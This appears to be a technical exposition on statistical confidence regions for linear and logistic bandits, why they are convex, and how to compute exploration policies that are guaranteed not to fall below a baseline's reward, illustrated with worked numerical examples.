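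Chen and colleagues avoid λ by assuming that the distribution of each new feature vector, given the previous ones, has a density at most C times that of some fixed distribution. If there are finitely many possible feature vectors, C never needs to exceed their number. The resulting bound on the squared norm grows roughly as √(dCT), much faster than the logarithm in the 2011 bound, so it is mainly useful when the scale of the features is unknown.

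The determinant term seems hard to remove, but the bias term can be reduced. In *Improved Algorithms for Stochastic Linear Bandits Using Tail Bounds for Martingale Mixtures*, Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2023) average over predictions of the rewards instead of over directions v, and adapt the averaging distribution as data arrive. Their region consists of the parameter vectors that fit the logged rewards closely enough and satisfy ‖θ‖ ≤ S. They report that these regions are tighter than those of 2011, in theory and in experiments.

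In the simplest version, the predictions come from the Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ²/λ. The squared radius is then the square of the noise term plus λS², whereas the 2011 radius is the noise term plus the bias term √λS. This difference explains some of the gain. In the five-parameter example, the radius falls from 4.6 + 1 = 5.6 to √(4.6² + 1²) = 4.7, close to the fixed-feature value of 4.3. After 10,000 rounds it is 6.7, against 7.6 for the 2011 bound, so most of the increase due to adaptively chosen features remains. In the running example with λ = 1, where the bias term is a large share of the total, the radius falls from 4.1 to 2.9.

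Knowing more about the noise can also reduce the radius. If the operator knows only that the noise lies between −1 and 1, the sub-Gaussian scale must be 1. Martinez-Taboada and colleagues give bounds that use the variance as well as the range. In the five-parameter example, if the operator knows that the standard deviation is at most 0.1, their Bennett-type bound reduces the noise part of the radius from 4.6 to about 2.0. This bound requires a fixed number of rounds.

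The same bound is much worse, about 11.8, when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the largest its range allows. The 2011 bound adds the determinant term to log(1/δ), while the leading term of the newer bound multiplies two quantities of about the same size. Martinez-Taboada and colleagues accept that the older bound is sharper when the standard deviation is close to the sub-Gaussian scale, as it is for clicks at rates near 0.5. Their method is more promising for low-variance rewards such as the shop sales discussed earlier. They also give a version that estimates the variance from the data and holds at all rounds, but its bound has an extra logarithmic factor.

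Their bounds also cover some unbounded noise with heavier tails than a Gaussian, for which the 2011 theorem gives no guarantee. Two competing results from 2025 apply only to bounded noise. According to Martinez-Taboada and colleagues, the bound by Metelli and colleagues has a constant of 73, compared with 2 in their own, and the bound by Akhavan and colleagues grows with the logarithm of the determinant instead of the square root of that logarithm.

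Other methods aim for coverage close to the nominal level rather than guaranteed coverage that may be far higher. *Accurate Inference for Adaptive Linear Models* (2017) reports that intervals from concentration inequalities were valid but conservative in all of its experiments, and develops less biased estimates to make intervals more accurate. *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (2021) requires a lower limit on the learner's exploration probabilities. Its experiments use an ε-greedy learner, which chooses at random in a fixed share of rounds (this ε is separate from the one in the safety constraint). A randomised baseline policy might meet the exploration condition, but a learner that has almost abandoned some arms would not. These methods produce intervals for particular parameters or combinations of them, so an operator searching over many policies would still have to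 combine the intervals into a region.

### When S is too low or rewards are not linear

If S is too low, the theorem no longer guarantees coverage, but how far coverage falls depends on where the data are. In the five-parameter example, suppose the operator sets S = 1 and the true θ has length 5. The worst-case bias is √λ × 5 = 5, but the actual bias is only 5/√21 = 1.1, because the log has plenty of data in every direction. The region allows for a bias of 1, so coverage barely falls.

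The full bias appears in directions without data. Suppose the 100 vectors are spread over only four of the five dimensions. Along the fifth, the estimate is 0 and V is still 1, so the interval for a new arm in that direction is 0 ± 5.4. If the arm's true mean is 3, the interval contains it even though S = 1 is wrong. If the true mean is 6, the interval excludes it in every log, and more data on the other four dimensions would not correct the estimate.

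Intersecting the ellipsoid with the ball ‖θ‖ ≤ S, as Flynn and colleagues do, would shorten this interval to [−1, 1]. The shorter interval is a great improvement if S is right, but it would exclude a true mean of 3. An operator who is unsure of S can reduce its influence by choosing a smaller λ. In the original example, with data in all five dimensions, changing λ from 1 to 0.01 raises the radius from 5.6 to 6.7 but reduces the effect of a given error in S to a tenth.

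Nonlinear rewards cause a more serious problem, because the region can shrink around a θ that mispredicts some arms' rewards. For example, if two arms have a single feature, with values x = 0.5 and x = 1, and true mean rewards of 0.3 and 0.4, no single θ fits both. If a learner logs 10,000 rounds of the first arm and none of the second, θ̂ is 0.6. With σ = 0.5 and λ = S = 1, the interval for the second arm is 0.6 ± 0.057. This excludes the true mean of 0.4, so a policy that relies on the interval may be unsafe. If the learner had logged only the second arm, θ̂ would be 0.4, and the region would understate the first arm's reward. The learner's choices therefore affect what the region converges to, as well as how fast it shrinks.

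The operator can allow for small departures from linearity by increasing the radius. If each arm's mean reward differs from xᵀθ by at most b, the departures add at most b√n to the V-norm of the error after n rounds, so the radius must increase by that amount. In the five-parameter example with b = 0.1, the increase is 1 after 100 rounds and 10 after 10,000, which is more than the original radius of 7.6. The interval for a unit-length arm then has a half-width of 0.39 instead of 0.17, plus 0.1 for that arm's departure from the model. More data cannot bring the total below about b(√d + 1), or 0.32.

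Rupf and colleagues assume linear rewards for their theory but report that their algorithm still earns high rewards in experiments where the assumption fails. A learner can do this with a poor model as long as it keeps observing the results of its choices, so the finding does not establish that the ellipsoid covers the true rewards. An operator who chooses one policy from one log has no later observations to correct the error. If rewards such as clicks follow a known curve instead of a straight line, a logistic model can replace the linear one.

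When each arm has many observations, the operator can check the linear model by also computing a box from the arms' separate means, with failure probability δ/2 for each region. If no θ in the ellipsoid gives mean rewards inside the box, either the linear model is wrong or an event of probability at most δ has occurred, and the operator should use the box alone. In the two-arm example, however, the check would not detect an error in the model, because the second arm has no observations and so its side of the box is [0,1].

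## Why the regions are convex and what convexity is for

The boxes and ellipsoids of the last three sections are all convex. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. That is, if r and r′ are in C, then so is tr + (1−t)r′ for every t between 0 and 1. Wan and colleagues assume that C is convex and note that the usual constructions make it so. The proofs are short. The safety guarantee does not depend on convexity.

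### Why boxes and ellipsoids are convex

A half-space is the set of points on one side of a flat boundary, such as all r with r·w ≥ c. It is convex because r·w is linear in r. If r·w and r′·w are both at least c, so is their weighted average t(r·w) + (1−t)(r′·w), which equals (tr + (1−t)r′)·w. Any intersection of convex sets is also convex, since the line segment between two of its points lies in each set. A box is the intersection of 2K half-spaces, one for each end of each interval, so it is convex.

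An ellipsoid is the set of points θ where the quadratic (θ−θ̂)ᵀA(θ−θ̂) is at most β². This quadratic is convex, meaning that its value at a point between two others is never above the weighted average of their values. So if it is at most β² at both ends of a line segment, it is at most β² all along the segment. The same argument applies to every sublevel set of a convex function, which is the set of points where the function is at most some limit.

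Clipping to [0,1]^K intersects the region with another box, so the result is still convex. In a linear bandit, the ellipsoid contains parameter vectors θ. Each arm's mean reward xᵀθ is linear in θ, so every line segment of parameters maps to a line segment of reward vectors, and the set of reward vectors is also convex.

### What convexity contributes

This example shows what changes when the region is not convex. A news site tested two headlines, one with a click rate near 0.8 and the other near 0.2, but the operator lost the record of which was which. The posterior therefore has two equal peaks, and a 95% credible region C consists of two discs of radius 0.05, centred on (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). The baseline is π0 = (0.5, 0.5) and ε = 0.1.

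The safety guarantee holds as before, because neither of its two premises depends on the shape of C.

The set of safe policies is also convex, even though C is not. Because the constraint is linear in π, each reward vector restricts the policies to a half-space. The safe policies are the intersection of these half-spaces with the set of all policies. In the example, they are the policies that give headline 1 a probability between about 0.43 and 0.57. An operator can therefore randomise safely between any two safe policies.

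Convexity of C matters for computation. The operator tests a policy by minimising r·w over C, with w = π − (1−ε)π0 as before. Because r·w is linear in r, if C is convex and no nearby point gives a lower value, then no point in C does. If C is not convex, a search can stop before it finds the minimum. For the policy (0.3, 0.7), r·w is 0.17 at r = (0.2, 0.8) and −0.07 at r = (0.8, 0.2). A search that starts in the first disc and moves in small steps never reaches the second, so the test accepts an unsafe policy.

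Wan and colleagues say they assume convexity because it lets them find the most violated constraint efficiently. Some non-convex sets can also be searched quickly. If the set consists of only two discs, the operator can search each one and take the lower result. Convexity alone does not guarantee a fast search, because the computer also needs a usable description of the set. Boxes and ellipsoids have simple descriptions, and *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) reports that linear problems with uncertain coefficients are tractable for most uncertainty sets of practical interest, including these two.

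### Replacing a region by its convex hull

If C is not convex, the operator can replace it with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. For a linear constraint, this excludes no policies. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of points r_1, …, r_m in C, with nonnegative weights t_1, …, t_m that sum to 1. Its value in the safety test is

(t_1r_1 + … + t_mr_m)·w = t_1(r_1·w) + … + t_m(r_m·w).

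If a policy passes at every point of C, every term on the right is nonnegative, so the policy also passes at every point of the hull. The converse holds because the hull contains C. Adding the hull's boundary points doesn't change which policies pass, because a limit of nonnegative values of r·w can't be negative. Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, give the same argument in terms of the worst case, which is equal for the two sets. *Solution of Robust Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) states the result for the closed convex hull.

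In the example, the hull is a band joining the two discs, and it includes (0.5, 0.5). The posterior gives almost no probability to both headlines being average, but including this point does no harm, because its value in the test is the average of the values at (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) and can't be negative unless one of them is. The value at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.05 for every policy.

Other convex sets around C can exclude safe policies. The smallest disc that contains both small discs has centre (0.5, 0.5) and radius 0.47. If this disc is used as the region, the probability of headline 1 must lie between 0.445 and 0.555, a narrower range than the original region allows.

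Taking the hull also doesn't by itself make a hard search easy. The lowest value of r·w is the same over C and its hull, so any fast method for the hull would also solve the original problem. Taking the hull helps when it has a simple description that C lacks.

For a nonlinear requirement, using the hull can rule out good options. Suppose the operator plans a short trial to find out which headline is better and will then use only that one. The long-run click rate will be max(r_1, r_2), which the operator wants to be at least 0.7. Every point in the two discs meets this requirement, because the better headline's rate is always at least 0.75. But the hull also contains (0.5, 0.5), where the better rate is only 0.5, so an operator who used the hull would reject a plan that the original region supports.

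Gorissen and colleagues list four simplifying assumptions that can be made without loss of generality in linear problems. Convexity of the uncertainty set is the only one they say can fail in nonlinear problems. Replacing the set with its convex hull is still harmless whenever the acceptable reward vectors form a closed convex set. For example, the requirement that both headlines have rates of at least 0.1 is nonlinear when written as min(r_1, r_2) ≥ 0.1, but the acceptable vectors form a box, which is convex. With max(r_1, r_2) ≥ 0.7, an unacceptable vector can lie between two acceptable ones, so using the hull may reject a safe plan. It can never make an unsafe plan pass, because it only adds reward vectors to test.

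### Credible regions with several peaks

A posterior has infinitely many credible regions at any given level, as Pereyra (2016) points out in *Maximum-a-posteriori estimation with Bayesian confidence regions*. A common choice is the highest-density region, which contains every point where the posterior density exceeds some threshold. It has the smallest volume of all regions with the same probability.

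The highest-density region is convex if the posterior is log-concave, meaning that its density is proportional to exp(−g(r)) for a convex function g, because the region is then a sublevel set of g. Gaussian posteriors are log-concave, and remain so when the operator truncates them to the cube. A Beta(a, b) posterior is log-concave if a and b are both at least 1.

Finding the right threshold can require difficult integrals when there are many unknowns. Pereyra avoids them with a larger convex region that needs only the posterior's highest point, r̂. For K unknowns, it contains every r with

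g(r) ≤ g(r̂) + K + √(16K log(3/δ)).

For δ = 0.05, the result applies when K is at least 14. The region takes less computation but is wider. With a Gaussian posterior for 1,000 arms, it extends 50.1 posterior standard deviations along each axis, compared with 32.8 for the exact ellipsoid.

If the posterior has several peaks, the highest-density region may consist of several disconnected regions, as *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) notes. This can happen when the prior describes several types of arm. Suppose half of a site's past headlines were flops, with click rates distributed as N(0.2, 0.05²), and half were hits, with rates distributed as N(0.8, 0.05²). For an untried headline, the 95% highest-density region consists of the intervals [0.102, 0.298] and [0.702, 0.898].

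Filling the gap gives the hull [0.102, 0.898], which contains 97.5% of the probability. But an operator who needs only 95% can use [0.118, 0.882], which leaves out 2.5% at each end. The highest-density region has the smallest total length because it omits the gap, but omitting the gap does not loosen a linear constraint. For such a constraint, it is better to find a small convex region directly than to take the hull of the smallest region of any shape.

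### Logistic models

A logistic model often suits clicks better than a linear one. An arm with features x gives a reward of 1 with probability μ(xᵀθ), where μ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In this model, convexity becomes a problem in both the region for θ and the safety test.

The slope of the curve determines how much a reward reveals about θ. Where the curve is nearly flat, very different parameters predict almost the same click rate. An ellipsoid uses one shape matrix for all candidate parameters, so it must allow for the flattest part of the curve. Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020) show in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* that this can multiply the radius by a factor κ, the reciprocal of the smallest slope that the possible arms and parameters allow. If some arms have click rates of one in a thousand, κ is about 1,000.

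Their own region measures the error at each candidate θ with a matrix based on the slopes at that θ:

‖g(θ) − g(θ̂)‖_{H(θ)⁻¹} ≤ γ.

Here g(θ) is the sum of μ(x_kᵀθ)x_k over the logged rounds plus λθ, and H(θ) is the sum of μ′(x_kᵀθ)x_kx_kᵀ over the same rounds plus λI, where μ′ is the slope of μ. The radius γ does not contain κ. But the matrix H(θ) changes with θ, so the region is not an ellipsoid and need not be convex. Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2020) write in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* that no standard method is guaranteed to optimise over it, even approximately.

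Their solution is to enclose this region in a convex one based on the log-loss. For logged rewards y_k, the log-loss is

L(θ) = the sum over rounds of log(1 + exp(x_kᵀθ)) − y_kx_kᵀθ,

plus a regularisation term. It is convex because the slope of log(1 + e^z) is μ(z), which always increases with z. The new region contains every θ that satisfies ‖θ‖ ≤ S and has a log-loss within a fixed threshold of the minimum, so it is the intersection of a ball and a sublevel set. *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) constructs a convex relaxation for the same reason in a model with more than two possible outcomes.

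Unlike the convex hull, this relaxation can weaken the regret bound, because it may be larger than necessary. In *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion*, Lee, Yun and Jun (2023) compare regret bounds whose leading terms grow as S^1.5 with the original region and as S^2.5 with the relaxation. They derive a smaller threshold for the log-loss, which reduces the growth to S while keeping the region convex. Minimizing L only approximately can't reduce the region's coverage, because the calculated minimum is then too high, which makes the region larger.

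The constants can still be large. With five parameters, S = 5, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 rounds, Lee and colleagues' threshold is about 311. A theorem from 2024, used in *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback* (2026), reduces it to about 46. In a Gaussian model, these thresholds would correspond to radii of 25 and 9.6, compared with 3.3 for the χ² ellipsoid, which doesn't account for adaptive choices.

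Many researchers still prefer ellipsoids because they are easier to analyse. *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback* (2026) starts with a likelihood-based region and then relaxes it to an ellipsoid. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025), a paper on safe classification, uses an ellipsoid but notes that tighter regions exist. In its setting κ is at most 6, so the loss of tightness is moderate. *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) attributes some of the looseness in its regret bound to using simple ellipsoids.

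### When the value is not linear in the parameters

Even with a convex region for θ, the safety test for a logistic model may have false minima. This problem doesn't arise for an algorithm that only wants the highest plausible click rate of one arm. Since μ always increases, the algorithm can maximise xᵀθ, which is linear, and Abeille and colleagues do this separately for each arm. The safety test instead combines the arms:

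w_1μ(x_1ᵀθ) + … + w_Kμ(x_Kᵀθ) ≥ 0.

The weights usually have different signs, and μ is convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones, so the sum can have several local minima.

Suppose there are two arms with a single feature, x = 1 for arm 1 and x = 4 for arm 2, and the region for θ is the interval from 0 to 2. The baseline picks each arm half the time, and the new policy picks them with probabilities (0.9, 0.1), so w = (0.45, −0.35).

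| θ | Click rate, arm 1 | Click rate, arm 2 | Value of the new policy | Required value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 0.6 | 0.646 | 0.917 | 0.673 | 0.703 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.846 |

The policy passes at both ends of the interval but fails in between, where arm 2 is much better than arm 1. Checking the two ends would be enough in a linear model, but here the possible reward vectors form a curve instead of a straight line. The constraint is still linear in the rewards, so replacing the curve with its convex hull would exclude no safe policies. However, with many arms and parameters, the hull generally has no simple description.

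The set of safe policies is still convex, because the value is linear in π for each fixed θ. The only difficulty is finding the worst θ. One solution is to compute the lowest and highest value of xᵀθ for each arm and convert them to click rates, which gives a box of rewards. This box needs no Bonferroni correction, because all its intervals contain the true click rates whenever the region contains the true θ. However, it loses the relationship between the arms' click rates. If the region for θ in the example runs only from 0 to 0.2, the policy is safe for every θ in it, with a lowest test value of 0.006. The box combines the lowest rate for arm 1 with the highest for arm 2, which can't occur together, and gives −0.016, so the operator would reject the policy.

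With one or two parameters, the operator can check a grid of values instead. The slope of μ is at most 1/4, so the test value in the example changes by at most 0.4625 per unit of θ. If the grid points are 0.01 apart, the lowest value between them is at most 0.0023 below the lowest value on the grid. The 21 points from 0 to 0.2 are therefore enough to prove the policy safe over the whole interval. The same spacing in five dimensions would require about four million points.

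## Computing a policy that is safe for every reward in the region

A policy π passes the safety test if r·w ≥ 0 for every reward vector r in the region C, where w = π − (1−ε)π0. This test imposes infinitely many constraints, but for a given policy the operator needs to check only the worst-case reward, the r in C that minimises r·w. Boxes and ellipsoids both have a short formula for this reward, which makes the search for a good policy an ordinary optimisation problem.

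### The worst-case reward

In a box, each arm's mean can take any value in its interval, whatever the other means are, so the operator can minimise r·w one arm at a time. If w_a is negative, the policy picks arm a less often than the reduced baseline (1−ε)π0 does, and the worst case is that the arm is as good as its interval allows. Otherwise the worst case is the lower end. If the interval runs from L_a to U_a, the whole constraint becomes

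min(w_1L_1, w_1U_1) + … + min(w_KL_K, w_KU_K) ≥ 0.

In the running example with the Bonferroni box, the uniform policy has w = (−0.207, 0.063, 0.243). The worst-case reward takes the upper end for arm 1 and the lower ends for the others, which gives (0.563, 0.511, 0.245). The policy fails because r·w is −0.024 at this reward. Since r·w is 0.032 at the sample means, the policy looks safe, but the log has too little data to prove it.

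For a linear bandit, let c = w_1x_1 + … + w_Kx_K, the same combination of the arms' feature vectors. The test value is then cᵀθ. Any θ in the ellipsoid ‖θ − θ̂‖_V ≤ β can be written as θ̂ + V^{−½}u with ‖u‖ ≤ β. Its test value is cᵀθ̂ + (V^{−½}c)ᵀu, which is lowest when u has length β and points directly against V^{−½}c. The constraint is therefore

cᵀθ̂ − β‖c‖_{V⁻¹} ≥ 0,

and the worst-case parameter vector is θ̂ − βV⁻¹c/‖c‖_{V⁻¹}. Zhu and Kveton derive the same result for an ellipsoid described by its covariance matrix. Wan and colleagues print V where this formula needs V⁻¹, the same inversion as in their norm.

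For the policy (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the worst-case reward in the running example's credible ellipsoid is (0.526, 0.527, 0.400). Most of the error falls on arm 2, where it does the most damage, and arm 3 barely moves from its posterior mean of 0.406. The worst case in a box would instead move arm 3 to the end of its interval, however little that mattered.

If the operator has clipped the ellipsoid to the cube, the formula may return a point outside the cube. The test is then stricter than necessary but still safe.

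When the policy depends on a context, each entry of w is multiplied by the probability of its context, and the sum runs over all contexts and arms. A reliable gain for one type of user can then make up for a shortfall for another, which the no-data rule never allows. Both papers assume that the operator knows how common each context is, usually because there are many records of past contexts.

### Choosing an objective

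The safety constraint only determines which policies are allowed. Among these, Zhu and Kveton want a logging policy that collects data on every arm, so they maximize the smallest probability the policy gives to any arm. Suppose the operator runs a policy π for n rounds and estimates another policy's value by weighting each reward by that policy's probability of choosing the arm, divided by π's. If rewards lie in [0,1], the error is at most g√(log(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1−δ, where g is one divided by the smallest probability in π. Without a safety constraint, the uniform policy has the lowest g.

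Without data, the operator can only distribute the free share ε. Zhu and Kveton do this by water-filling, which raises the lowest probability until it equals the next lowest, then raises those two together, and so on until the free share is used up. In the running example, ε = 0.1 and the minimum probabilities are 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. The whole free share goes to arm 3, giving (0.54, 0.27, 0.19). With ε = 0.3, the minimum probabilities are 0.42, 0.21 and 0.07, and water-filling gives (0.42, 0.29, 0.29).

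No safe policy has a higher minimum probability. Every arm that received extra probability is at the common lowest level, so a policy with a higher minimum would have to give all of those arms more. It would have to take that probability from an arm already at its safety minimum, which would make the policy unsafe.

In the example, mixing the baseline with as much uniform exploration as the no-data rule permits gives (0.54, 0.3075, 0.1525). This is worse than water-filling because some of the exploration goes to arm 2, which already has plenty of probability. Zhu and Kveton find that such a mixture is optimal only if the baseline uses at most two distinct probabilities or the safety constraint is loose enough.

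Wan and colleagues, who compare a target policy π1 with the baseline, want the estimated difference in value to have a low variance. This variance depends on unknown means and noise levels. They replace these by upper bounds common to all arms, which leaves the task of minimising

(π1(1) − π0(1))²/π(1) + … + (π1(K) − π0(K))²/π(K).

The resulting policy has the lowest worst-case variance. Without a safety constraint, it picks each arm with probability proportional to the gap between the two policies' probabilities for that arm. If the target in the running example is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), this gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). That policy is safe for every reward in the box, with r·w at least 0.045, so the safety constraint does not change the solution here. The sum that bounds the variance is 0.36, compared with 0.43 for mixing a tenth of the target into the baseline and 0.41 for the best policy under the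 no-data rule. Using the log therefore reduces the bound by only 12% relative to the best no-data policy.

An operator who knew the rewards could do better still. For clicks, Douglas and colleagues show that the best policy for estimating a target policy's value picks each arm in proportion to the target's probability times the square root of the arm's click rate. This policy never earns less than the target. If the true click rates equaled the sample means, it would be about (0.287, 0.628, 0.085) and earn 0.554, compared with 0.55 for the target. Collecting good data therefore need not reduce rewards below the target's, but the policy can still be unsafe if the target is much worse than the baseline.

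### Adding constraints one at a time

A standard way to handle infinitely many constraints is the cutting-plane method, which Wan and colleagues adapt as follows:

1. Find the best policy that satisfies the constraints on a list. At the start, the list is empty.
2. Find the worst-case reward for that policy.
3. If r·w is nonnegative there, stop. Otherwise add the constraint for that reward vector to the list and return to step 1.

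Each new constraint is linear in π and rules out the current policy, so it is called a "cut". *Mean Robust Optimization* (2022) describes the same loop, except that the list starts with the constraint at the nominal value, which here would be the vector of sample means. In the running example, this loop would begin from the same policy, because the uniform policy satisfies that constraint.

With the Bonferroni box and Zhu and Kveton's objective, the method needs two cuts:

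| Cuts so far | Best policy | Worst-case reward | r·w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.563, 0.511, 0.245) | −0.0244 |
| 1 | (0.465, 0.268, 0.268) | (0.563, 0.689, 0.245) | −0.0004 |
| 2 | (0.463, 0.270, 0.267) | (0.563, any, 0.245) | 0 |

The policy after one cut gives arm 2 slightly less than 0.27, its share under the reduced baseline. The worst case for arm 2 is then the upper end of its interval instead of the lower end, and the policy narrowly fails the test. The final policy gives arm 2 exactly 0.27, so that arm's reward no longer affects the test. It moves 0.077 from arm 1's minimum of 0.54 to arm 3, which also gets the free tenth and so rises by 0.177. In the worst case, arm 1 is worth 0.563 and arm 3 is worth 0.245, so the loss from arm 1 and the gain from arm 3 are both 0.0435.

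The table below compares the policies by how many rounds they need, on average, to collect 1,000 new observations of the least-used arm.

| Policy | Smallest probability | Rounds for 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Best uniform mixture, no data | 0.153 | 6,557 |
| Water-filling, no data | 0.19 | 5,263 |
| Safe for the Bonferroni box | 0.267 | 3,743 |
| Uniform, no safety constraint | 0.333 | 3,000 |

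Using the log closes just over half of the gap between water-filling and the uniform policy. It helps even more when the operator estimates the values of other policies, because the error bound is proportional to g. The policy from the box needs about half as many rounds as water-filling to reach the same bound.

### Solving the problem directly

For a box, the operator can avoid cuts. Zhu and Kveton introduce one extra variable z_a per arm and require that z_a ≤ w_aL_a and z_a ≤ w_aU_a for every arm, and that the z_a sum to at least zero. These 2K+1 linear constraints replace the infinitely many original ones. With their objective, this gives a linear program that standard software can solve directly.

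They also give a second version, based on linear-programming duality. It writes each arm's entry in w as a gain minus a loss, both nonnegative. It then multiplies each gain by the lower end of the arm's interval and each loss by the upper end, and requires the total of the gain terms minus the loss terms to be nonnegative. Increasing an arm's gain and loss by the same amount can't help the policy pass, because the upper end is never below the lower end.

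For an ellipsoid, the direct reformulation is β‖c‖_{V⁻¹} ≤ cᵀθ̂, a second-order cone constraint, which is a convex type that specialised solvers can handle. Neither direct reformulation nor adding cuts is always faster. *On the convergence of cutting-plane methods for robust optimization with ellipsoidal uncertainty sets* (Mínguez and Casero-Alonso, 2019) and *Mean Robust Optimization* both cite the same computational study, which found no clear winner.

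### Why stopping early is dangerous

The cutting-plane method approaches the set of safe policies from outside. Each policy before the last is optimized under only some of the constraints, so it scores at least as well on the objective as the final policy but is unsafe for some reward in the region. An operator who stops after a fixed number of cuts may therefore deploy an unsafe policy. In the example, stopping before the first cut would return the uniform policy.

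If the region is a box, the method must finish, at least in exact arithmetic, because each failed check can add a new corner to the list and a box has finitely many corners. A box has eight corners for three arms but 2^1000 for 1,000 arms, so this argument gives no useful limit on the running time. An ellipsoid has no corners, and the policies may approach the boundary of the safe set without reaching it. Mínguez and Casero-Alonso prove that the method then finishes in finitely many steps only up to a chosen tolerance, meaning that it accepts a solution that violates the constraints by less than this amount.

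Wan and colleagues argue that their policies are safe because their optimisation problems can be solved exactly. That holds if the last policy passes the check, but their algorithm returns its current policy whenever the loop ends. If a tolerance or time limit ends the loop, that policy needs repair.

Mixing in some of the baseline makes an unsafe policy safe. Suppose the policy's worst-case value of r·w is −v and the baseline's is s. A mixture that gives the baseline a share of at least v/(v+s) is safe for every reward in the region, because for each r the mixture's r·w is the weighted average of the two policies' values. In the example, s is 0.044, a tenth of the baseline's lowest plausible value. The policy after one cut has v = 0.0004, so a baseline share of 1% makes it safe. The mixture's smallest probability is 0.266, almost as high as the optimum.

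This repair can also be used on its own to compute a safe policy. Starting from the uniform policy, the formula gives a baseline share of 36%. Checking smaller shares one by one shows that 32% is enough, because the two policies have different worst-case rewards. The resulting policy has a smallest probability of 0.258 and achieves most of the optimal policy's gain without optimisation software. The repair requires a positive s, so it may not work if the baseline's value can be zero in the region.

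The operator can also build in a margin by requiring r·w ≥ η for every reward vector on the list, for some small positive η, while still stopping as soon as the worst case is nonnegative. If rewards lie in [0,1], each new policy must then differ from every rejected one by at least η in total probability. Only finitely many policies can be that far apart, so the loop ends with a safe policy, whether the region is an ellipsoid or a box. The margin also protects against rounding errors, but it slightly worsens the objective.

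These repairs help only if the search for the worst case is correct. *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles* (Mutapcic and Boyd, 2009) shows that alternating between optimisation and worst-case analysis converges to the best robust solution when the worst-case analysis is exact. The formulas for boxes and ellipsoids are exact, but a search over a logistic model may not be.

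### The Frank–Wolfe variant for linear bandits

In a linear bandit, the objective also becomes harder to handle. Wan and colleagues estimate the difference between the two policies by regression. Let d̄ be the difference between their average feature vectors, G0 the sum of xxᵀ over the rounds already logged, and G(π) the average of xxᵀ under the new policy. For T new rounds, they minimise

d̄ᵀ(T·G(π) + G0)⁻¹d̄,

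which approximates the variance of the estimate apart from the noise variance. The old log enters the objective here, so a new round is worth less in a direction that the log has already covered. Zhu and Kveton instead minimise the largest value of xᵀG(π)⁻¹x over all arms, the linear counterpart of g.

Both objectives are convex, but an ordinary gradient step may leave the safe set, and finding the nearest safe policy after each step takes a lot of computation. The two papers therefore use the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. It replaces the objective with a linear approximation at the current policy and finds the safe policy that minimises this approximation. It then moves part of the way towards that policy, choosing the distance that most improves the true objective. With finitely many cuts, each minimisation is a linear program.

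The papers nest the two methods in opposite ways, which affects safety. Zhu and Kveton add cuts within each Frank–Wolfe step until the step's target passes the safety test. The algorithm starts at the baseline, and every later policy is a mixture of policies that passed. An operator can therefore stop between steps and have a safe policy, though perhaps not the best one.

Wan and colleagues put Frank–Wolfe inside the cutting-plane loop, so their intermediate policies may be unsafe. They suggest running only a few Frank–Wolfe steps per cut to save time, and write that this does not affect overall convergence. But Frank–Wolfe starts at the baseline, which passes the safety test, so after too few steps the loop may accept a policy that is safe but far from optimal. The operator should let Frank–Wolfe converge before accepting the result.

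### Experiments on the cost of safety

Zhu and Kveton's first example has two arms, a baseline of (0.2, 0.8) and ε = 0.1. The region is a disc of radius 0.316 around the estimated rewards. If the estimates are 1 and 2, the baseline favours the better arm, and their method returns (0.33, 0.67). This policy is exactly on the boundary in the ellipsoid formula, since cᵀθ̂ and the uncertainty term are both 0.05. If the estimates are 2 and 1, the baseline favours the worse arm, and the method returns the uniform policy. Mixing a tenth of uniform exploration into the baseline ignores the estimates, so it gives (0.23, 0.77) in both cases.

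The larger simulations use 100 arms with random feature vectors and a random baseline, repeated 50 times per setting. They compare the safe design with the same mixture and with the best design that ignores safety. The unconstrained design gives the most precise estimates but violates the safety constraint. The mixture is safe but gives the least precise estimates, and the safe design's precision is between the two. When there are many features or the constraint is loose, the safe design performs about as well as the unconstrained one. Designs that gave more precise estimates also led to better choices of arm from the collected data.

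A similar pattern appears with MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The arms are 100 images, the features are pixels, and one randomly chosen digit earns a reward of 1. A regression on the data gives the centre and shape of the ellipsoid. The safe design does not violate the constraint at any tested value of ε, and its precision is close to that of the unconstrained design.

These experiments measure what is lost by requiring safety, but they do not test the statistical guarantee. Zhu and Kveton define a violation as the worst case over the region itself, so a correctly computed safe design can't have one. When they need a true parameter vector to compare the choices of arm, they draw it from inside the region. The results therefore don't show how often a region built from a finite log would fail to contain the true rewards.

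### How much the log contributed

Wan and colleagues construct the region from logged data. In their main simulation, ten arms have means drawn uniformly from [0,1], the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 3, and the log has 100 rounds. The safe policy then runs for 500 rounds to compare a target policy with the baseline. Over 2,000 runs with δ = 0.05, they measure the error of the estimated difference, the power to detect a better target policy, and the average loss from safety violations.

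Their method has lower error and higher power than both the mixture and Zhu and Kveton's design, with negligible safety losses. The advantage over Zhu and Kveton's design is expected, since that design uses rounds on arms that don't matter for the difference. Uniform sampling and an even split between the two policies are slightly more accurate when ε is very small, but risky.

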